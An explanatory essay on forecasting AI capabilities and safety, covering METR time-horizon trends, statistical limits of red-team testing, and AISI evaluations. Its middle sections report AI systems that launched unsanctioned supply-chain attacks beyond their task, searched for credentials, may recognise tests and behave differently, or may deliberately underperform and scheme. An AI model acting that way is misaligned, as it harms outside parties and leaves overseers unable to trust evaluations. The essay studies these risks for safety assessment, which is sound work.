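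METR's researchers have long trusted the growth rate more than any single horizon. The METR note says that task lengths in the suite span a factor of about 10,000, so even large errors in the human times should have little effect on the growth rate. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports this. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the note also reports an objection from Tom Cunningham, a METR colleague, that most of the longest tasks have only estimated times. If those estimates are consistently too high or too low, METR could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler also could not rule out that METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, which could alter the doubling time.

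### Growth curves that agree about the past

An exponential trend assumes that every doubling takes the same time. On its results page, METR defends this choice by reporting that a straight line and a hyperbola fitted the horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much less well. METR also rejects an S-shaped curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing. That is only weak evidence against an S-shaped curve, since the early part of one is almost exponential. If horizons followed a logistic curve towards a ceiling of 1,000 hours, their growth rate at 12 hours would be only 1.2% below the exponential rate.

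An independent reanalysis of METR's data, covering systems up to December 2025, compared an exponential trend with two curves that grow faster and one that levels off. All four predicted results left out of the fit about equally well, but their forecasts differed greatly. The curve that levels off almost never reached month-long tasks. A METR researcher replied that data from before 2023 would probably be evidence against some of the curves. When the analyst added the older data, the four still performed about equally well.

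A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the first doubling takes four months, and compare three assumptions about the later ones.

| Each later doubling takes | Growth after one year | Growth after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the one before | 7 times | About 110 times |
| The same time | 8 times | 512 times |
| 10% less time than the one before | 10 times | Almost 4 million times |

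After one year, the three results differ by less than the usual uncertainty in a single horizon. After three years, they no longer agree in any useful way, and under the last assumption the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. The METR note gives a real example of this sensitivity from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. Changing a similar coefficient in the project's model can move the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

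The shape of the trend also depends on whether multiplying the human completion time by a given factor always adds the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced METR's assumed relationship between time and difficulty with a flexible curve, using results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly changed between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. By Lee's figures, the leading horizon took 21 months to rise from 4 minutes to 40, then 14 months to rise from 40 minutes to 12 hours. If Fithian is right, the later progress was more impressive than METR's plot suggests, because most of the earlier rise was across a range where difficulty hardly changed.

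Forecasters cannot determine the shape of the trend from the horizons alone, so they need evidence about what drives it. One possible reason for faster growth is that AI systems now help build their successors. This may explain METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times for the increase in benchmark progress. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI.

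Evidence from daily work suggests slower growth. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts based on METR's data with figures that OpenAI has published about its own use of AI systems. From June to October 2026, the length of tasks that the systems completed with 80% success inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied. The two findings may both be correct, because Anthropic's scores come from benchmarks and OpenAI's figures come from ordinary research work. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it found may not extend to tasks whose results are hard to check, because AI systems are easiest to train on problems with checkable answers. A forecaster may therefore need a different growth curve for each kind of work, but has only a few months of data for the kinds that are hardest to score.

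## Claims that a more capable AI system will still behave safely

A time horizon measures what an AI system can do when it tries to complete a task. Before releasing a system, a developer also needs to know how often it will do something harmful that nobody asked for, such as attacking computers unrelated to the task. Developers usually estimate this by running many tests and counting the failures. The count can support a precise statement about the system they tested. Applying it to a more capable successor assumes that the successor behaves in much the same way, and the count provides no evidence for that.

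### What a clean test result supports

Suppose an AI system has the same probability, p, of failing in each of n independent tests. The chance that it passes them all is (1 − p)ⁿ. If evaluators see no failures, they can ask how high p could be while still giving a clean result 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call the result the *rule of three*. If 300 tests produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. With 3,000 tests, the bound falls to about 0.1%.

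In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) uses this old result to work out which safety claims a set of tests can support. In a *red-team* evaluation, testers deliberately try to make a system do harm. AdvBench, a widely used test set, contains 520 harmful requests. If a system responds safely to all of them, its failure rate is probably below 0.57%, or one in 174. At that rate, a system that received a million such requests a day could fail 5,700 times. The table shows how easily a system with a rare fault could pass.

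| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 520 tests | Chance of no failures in 2,100 tests | Tests needed to bring that chance down to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | Almost zero | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 12% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 81% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 98% | 299,572 |

Kaur examined eight test collections, the largest of which has 2,100 items, and concludes that such collections are large enough for common kinds of harm but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

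The calculation is a predictive model. Its coefficient is p, and its form includes the assumptions that the tests are independent and that p is the same in use as in the tests. More tests narrow the uncertainty about p but do not check either assumption.

Test prompts are often variations on a few templates, so a system that handles one prompt safely will probably handle others from the same template safely too. If the prompts come in groups of 25 and results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. The upper bound then rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%.

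The test prompts may also differ from the requests the system receives in use. Kaur compared AdvBench and another collection, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user requests. By two measures of similarity, the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the requests. The requests were ordinary ones, so the comparison doesn't show how well the prompts represent real attacks. But without some reason to think that test results predict behavior in use, a test that finds no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use.

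Better tests can help more than additional ones. Suppose a team of skilled testers finds a fault in 90% of its campaigns against unsafe systems, and wrongly reports one in 10% of its campaigns against safe systems. A single campaign that reports no fault then cuts the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that evaluators would need about 4,400 fixed prompts to get equally strong evidence for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. But to measure the 90% figure, the team has to try its methods on a system known to have the fault. If the fault is harder to find in a new system, the figure will be too high.

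What a clean result shows also depends on which runs count as tests. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, report on four leading AI systems that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. They found no confirmed case of a system sabotaging safety research, but two of the systems often refused to take part in the research. A refusal gives little information about how a system would behave while doing the work, so an evaluator applying the rule of three should count only the runs in which the system had a real opportunity to sabotage the research.

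### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

The rule of three counts every passed test equally, although some may have come much closer to failure than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses those differences to predict failures in a large deployment from a small sample, and its method is the best argument for treating safety as a statistical problem.

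A language system picks its words at random according to probabilities it calculates, so the same request can produce different answers. A request that usually produces a refusal may have a one in a million chance of producing dangerous instructions. Jones and colleagues call this chance the request's *elicitation probability*. In most of their experiments, they calculated it directly from the probabilities the system assigned to a particular harmful answer, which is much quicker than generating a million answers.

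Most of the risk comes from the few worst requests. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds. The method assumes that, for large n,

−log Q(n) = An^(−β)

where A and β are coefficients fitted to the ten highest probabilities in the sample. This is the same shape as OpenAI's formula for HumanEval, with the number of requests in place of compute. Suppose the worst request in 100 has a one in a million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. The logarithm has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4 in powers of ten. If it keeps shrinking by a third for each tenfold increase in requests, the worst request in 10,000 has a chance of about 1 in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about 1 in 60.

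To test the method, Jones and colleagues had an AI system write requests for instructions on making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They measured the requests' elicitation probabilities on two Claude systems and their base versions. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

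Across all the sample sizes, 72% of the forecasts of the worst request were within one power of ten, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

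These results show that developers can sometimes predict a failure before anyone observes it. Jones and colleagues caution that the ten highest values vary by chance from sample to sample, and that a small sample may not reveal how the worst cases behave. They also assume that the test requests and the later requests come from the same population and go to the same system. The forecast therefore applies to a larger number of requests to that system, but not to a more capable system, because further training may have changed every elicitation probability.

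### The same test on successive systems

In September 2026, AISI gave three OpenAI systems (GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra) the same kind of difficult cybersecurity challenge in a simulation. AISI recorded whether each system attacked software suppliers that were not part of its task, and switched off the filters that normally block such activity. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) describes the test, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the percentages in the table.

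| AI system | Runs with a complete unrequested attack | 95% interval if each system had 48 runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None | 0% to 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | 2% to 17% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% | 18% to 43% |

The intervals assume 48 runs each because that is the smallest equal number that gives both 6.3% (3 runs) and 29.2% (14 runs) after rounding. More runs would make the intervals narrower. If Sol and Astra had the same true rate, a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time with 48 runs each. Runs of the same scenario probably give similar results, which weakens this evidence somewhat.

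If a forecaster had tested only Sol and assumed that Astra would behave the same way, the interval would have extended only to 17%, well below the observed 29.2%. Ten times as many runs with the same share of attacks would have narrowed the interval to between 4% and 9%, making the forecaster more confident in the same wrong prediction. The sampling error in Sol's rate was parametric uncertainty. The larger error came from expecting Astra to have the same rate, an assumption that is part of the prediction's form.

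OpenAI found the opposite change in simulated internal coding tasks, where it recorded about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour by Astra as by Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the counts as 34 and 73 in 54,218 tasks, or about one task in 1,600 for Astra and one in 740 for Sol. This difference is also unlikely to be due to chance. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to take potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office settings.

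The rate of misbehaviour rose by a factor of 4.6 from Sol to Astra in AISI's test, but fell by a factor of 2.1 in OpenAI's coding simulation. Both results can be correct, because the tests covered different tasks and counted different kinds of failure. Even within OpenAI's simulation, Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials. A predictive model that gives each AI system a single rate of misbehaviour therefore has the wrong form. Forecasters have to specify the behaviour and the conditions, just as engineers specify the quantity of interest.

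The wording of the task also affected Astra's behavior. After AISI rewrote the instructions to make clear that only the listed local parts of the simulation were in scope, Astra took unsanctioned actions against outside targets in 4 of 49 samples from a subset of the scenarios, down from 26 under the earlier wording.

AISI designed the test after AI systems had taken similar unsanctioned actions against real targets. It had also disclosed an incident during one of its own routine evaluations, which compared two simulated networks using seven systems over 122 runs. The evaluators therefore knew from earlier incidents what to look for. AISI considers such incidents a valuable source of tests, but says that a full assessment must also find failures no earlier system has shown, and that how to do this is an open question. A test based on past failures has a limited validation domain, and repeating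 the test does not extend it.

### When an AI system recognises a test

The main limitation AISI named is that Astra may have noticed that its environment was a simulation and behaved differently as a result. A system that recognises a test might behave better because it expects someone to check, or worse because it expects no real harm. The 29.2% could therefore be too high or too low as an estimate of behaviour outside a simulation.

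The effect on a result with no failures is easier to calculate. Suppose a system always behaves safely when it recognises a test and fails at its normal rate when it doesn't. Then only the unrecognised tests provide evidence about its behaviour in use. The table shows the upper bound after 3,000 tests without a failure.

| Share of tests the system recognises | Informative tests | Upper bound on the failure rate in use |
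|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 1,500 | 0.2% |
| 90% | 300 | 1% |
| 99% | 30 | 10% |

If the system recognises every test, the results put no limit on the failure rate in use. Evaluators cannot solve this by adding tests of the same kind. Kaur similarly argues that if a system adopts one strategy whenever it infers that it is under test, all the results reflect that strategy.

Some AI systems could already distinguish tests from real use in 2025. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked systems to judge whether a conversation came from a test. Their measure is the chance that a system rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing scores 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and the human baseline was 0.92. These scores do not measure how often the system recognised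 tests without being asked, or whether it then changed its behaviour. By September 2026, OpenAI was listing awareness of evaluation among the limitations of its tests of Astra.

A system too weak to recognise a test cannot adjust its behaviour to one, so results from weaker systems don't reveal this effect. Test recognition resembles the chemistry of hot air in the Shuttle's re-entry, which the wind tunnel tests left out. It is worse in one respect, because it changes the measurements as well as the behaviour that evaluators want to predict. More realistic tests and checks against records of real use would reduce the problem. Evaluators could also look for the effect by making some tests more recognisable than others and seeing whether the failure rate changes.

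### Arguing that a system lacks the ability

A developer can avoid predicting a system's behaviour by arguing that the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried. Google DeepMind made this argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 to address *scheming*, in which a system secretly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. Google presented it as a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

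Google claims that a scheming system would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm. It also claims, based on tests on related tasks, that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. If both claims are true, Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming, whatever its goals are.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) reports a three-month review of the argument. The reviewers praised it as more explicit than most public justifications for releasing an AI system. They found that the test results moderately supported the claim that the system lacked the two abilities on Google's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack them in deployment. Google had not ruled out that the system deliberately did badly on the tests.

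The reviewers also questioned the claim that severe harm requires stealth. They pointed to a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike, which disrupted 8.5 million computers in July 2024, and a software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million within 45 minutes in 2012. Neither required concealment, but both were accidents, so they don't show that a scheming system could do the same on purpose. The Knight Capital loss also falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. CrowdStrike is the better counterexample, with estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the United Kingdom alone. It suggests that a single change to widely used software can do severe damage under ordinary supervision.

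Uncertainty about the test scores is largely parametric, and more tests of the same abilities would reduce it. The claim that harm requires both stealth and awareness is part of the argument's form. If that claim is false, perfect measurements of the two abilities won't make the conclusion reliable.

Even a sound argument of this kind stops being valid as systems improve. The reviewers asked developers to state how long a safety case remains valid, justify that period and say what observed behaviour would end it. They noted that some of the abilities behind stealth and awareness also make an AI system more useful, so developers are working to increase abilities that the system must lack for the argument to hold.

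### Margins between tests

Developers can leave a margin by acting before a system reaches a dangerous level. According to the reviewers, the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card describes *alert thresholds* set for this purpose. If a system stays below the alert threshold, Google assumes other systems developed before the next regular test will stay below the dangerous level.

That assumption holds only if abilities grow between tests by less than the margin separating the alert threshold from the dangerous level. If a dangerous ability grew as fast as METR's time horizons have since 2023, it would increase by a factor of 2.6 in six months. With tests that far apart, the dangerous level would have to be at least 2.6 times the alert threshold. A sudden improvement could still exceed that margin, which, like the X-43A's gain margin, would not protect against errors in the estimates used to calculate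 it.

When OpenAI concluded that Astra met its critical threshold for cybersecurity, it called for safeguards during development as well as before release. Tests of the finished system can't provide a measured margin during training, so until then a developer has to rely on tests of unfinished versions or on a forecast from earlier systems.

### Evidence about a system that does not exist yet

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) classifies safety decisions into four regimes, based on whether the system exists and whether anyone can observe and test it.

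| The system | Available evidence | What an evaluator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Exists, and direct tests can characterise its behaviour | Measurements of the system itself | The answer |
| Exists, but tests cannot cover everything it might do | Measurements in the tested range, similar systems and past use | Part of the answer |
| Does not exist yet, but is of a known kind | Earlier systems, components and mature theory | Whether the argument is reasonable in the light of theory and precedent |
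| Has no precedent | Analogies, historical base rates and theoretical arguments | The quality of the reasoning |

The uncertainty becomes more epistemic further down the table. Evaluators can study the random behaviour of an existing system by running it repeatedly, but for a system nobody has built, they mostly need to know whether the theory and assumptions are right.

Barrett and colleagues point out that licensing authorities regularly approve safety-critical designs before anyone builds them, relying on mature theory as well as experience with earlier designs. Developers of a more capable AI system can study earlier systems, but they have little theory of how behaviour will change, whereas reliable theory justified extrapolating to a heavier mass in the spring and damper example. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, note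 that developers discover a system's abilities after training instead of specifying them in advance. The evidence that the next AI system is safe is therefore weaker than the evidence for a new design of a familiar machine, even though the system may look like a familiar kind of product.

### The chance that the analysis is wrong

In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg proposed a way to include this weakness in estimates of the risk of rare disasters. Their main example was the claim that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, could not destroy the Earth. A calculation may put the probability of a disaster at one in a billion, but its theory, model or arithmetic may be wrong. If the chance of such a flaw is much greater than one in a billion, the calculated figure gives little information about the actual risk.

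Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the analysis is sound. The total probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where P(X | A) is the probability of X if A is true. Suppose tests of an AI system put the risk of a serious failure at 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance that the tests do not apply to the system in use, and that the risk is then 10%. The first term is 0.0001 × 0.95, or 0.0095%. The second is 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5%. The total is about 0.51%, and the second term supplies 98% of it.

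Further tests that reduced the risk in the first term to zero would lower the total by less than 2%. Halving the chance that the tests don't apply would lower it by almost half. A developer with a limited budget would therefore do better to find out whether the tests apply than to run more of them.

Readers may object that the 5% and the 10% are guesses, so the next table uses lower values for both and keeps the tested risk at 1 in 10,000.

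| Chance that the analysis does not apply | Risk if it does not apply | Total risk | Share from the second term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 0.51% | 98% |
| 5% | 1% | 0.06% | 84% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.02% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.011% | 9% |

The objection is right about the total, which falls by a factor of 46 from the first row to the last, so 0.51% should not be quoted as a measured risk. The conclusion that the second term dominates depends less on the two guesses, because it holds until their product is about 50 times smaller than in the first row. Someone who rejects that conclusion needs a reason to think that the analysis is very unlikely to be wrong, or that an error in it would do little harm.

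Evaluators could replace part of the guesswork by checking earlier safety analyses against later experience. If 2 out of 40 had failed to apply, the estimated failure rate would be 5%, with a 95% interval from about 0.6% to 17%. If the risk after such a failure is still 10%, the second term accounts for 86% of the total even at the bottom of the interval. But the earlier analyses would have to resemble the new one, and the most worrying reason for a failure may be a capability that none of the earlier systems had.

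The risk that remains if the analysis fails is harder to estimate. A system whose analysis is flawed may still be safe for reasons the analysis left out. The sensible estimate is the risk that an informed person would assign without seeing the analysis. People disagree widely about that figure for advanced AI, and the formula cannot resolve their disagreement.

### Taking smaller steps

Supporters of gradual deployment accept that long extrapolations are unreliable and propose to avoid them. If each new system is only slightly more capable than the last, and developers test it and watch it in limited use before continuing, every prediction stays close to the tested range. Barrett and colleagues recommend making decisions this way because observing a real system gives evaluators evidence they cannot get from a plan.

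AISI's tests of Astra give this view some support. The 6.3% rate for Sol showed that the behaviour existed, and testing Astra before its public release revealed the increase, so nobody had to predict Astra's rate from Sol alone.

But developers cannot always tell in advance how large a step will be. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and predicted that no system released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. The next system, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. With 11 successes in 11 runs, GPT-6 Astra's success rate is above 76% with 95% confidence.

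The test exaggerates what the systems could do to a real company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had disabled the systems' safeguards, that no security team was responding to the attack, and that a faulty router setting gave the systems a better starting position than AISI intended. The test measures ability, and a system that can break into a network may never do so unasked. But it shows that successive releases can differ greatly in an ability that matters for safety, even when experts expect a smaller difference.

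A developer can limit the number of users, the tools a system may use or the increase in ability from one system to the next. Starting with a few users reduces the harm from a common fault and provides data on real use. If a developer monitors 100,000 uses and finds no failure, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 3 in 100,000. If monitoring catches only half of the failures, the bound doubles. But a system is just as capable with a hundred users as with a hundred million, so a developer that limits the release still needs to limit the increase in ability.

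Gradual deployment also assumes that developers can notice a failure and recover from it before taking the next step. This assumption fits common, visible failures well, but not a system that behaves well only when observed, or a first failure that does irreversible damage. In those cases, developers would need to limit what the system can reach in ways that work even if their prediction of its behaviour is wrong.
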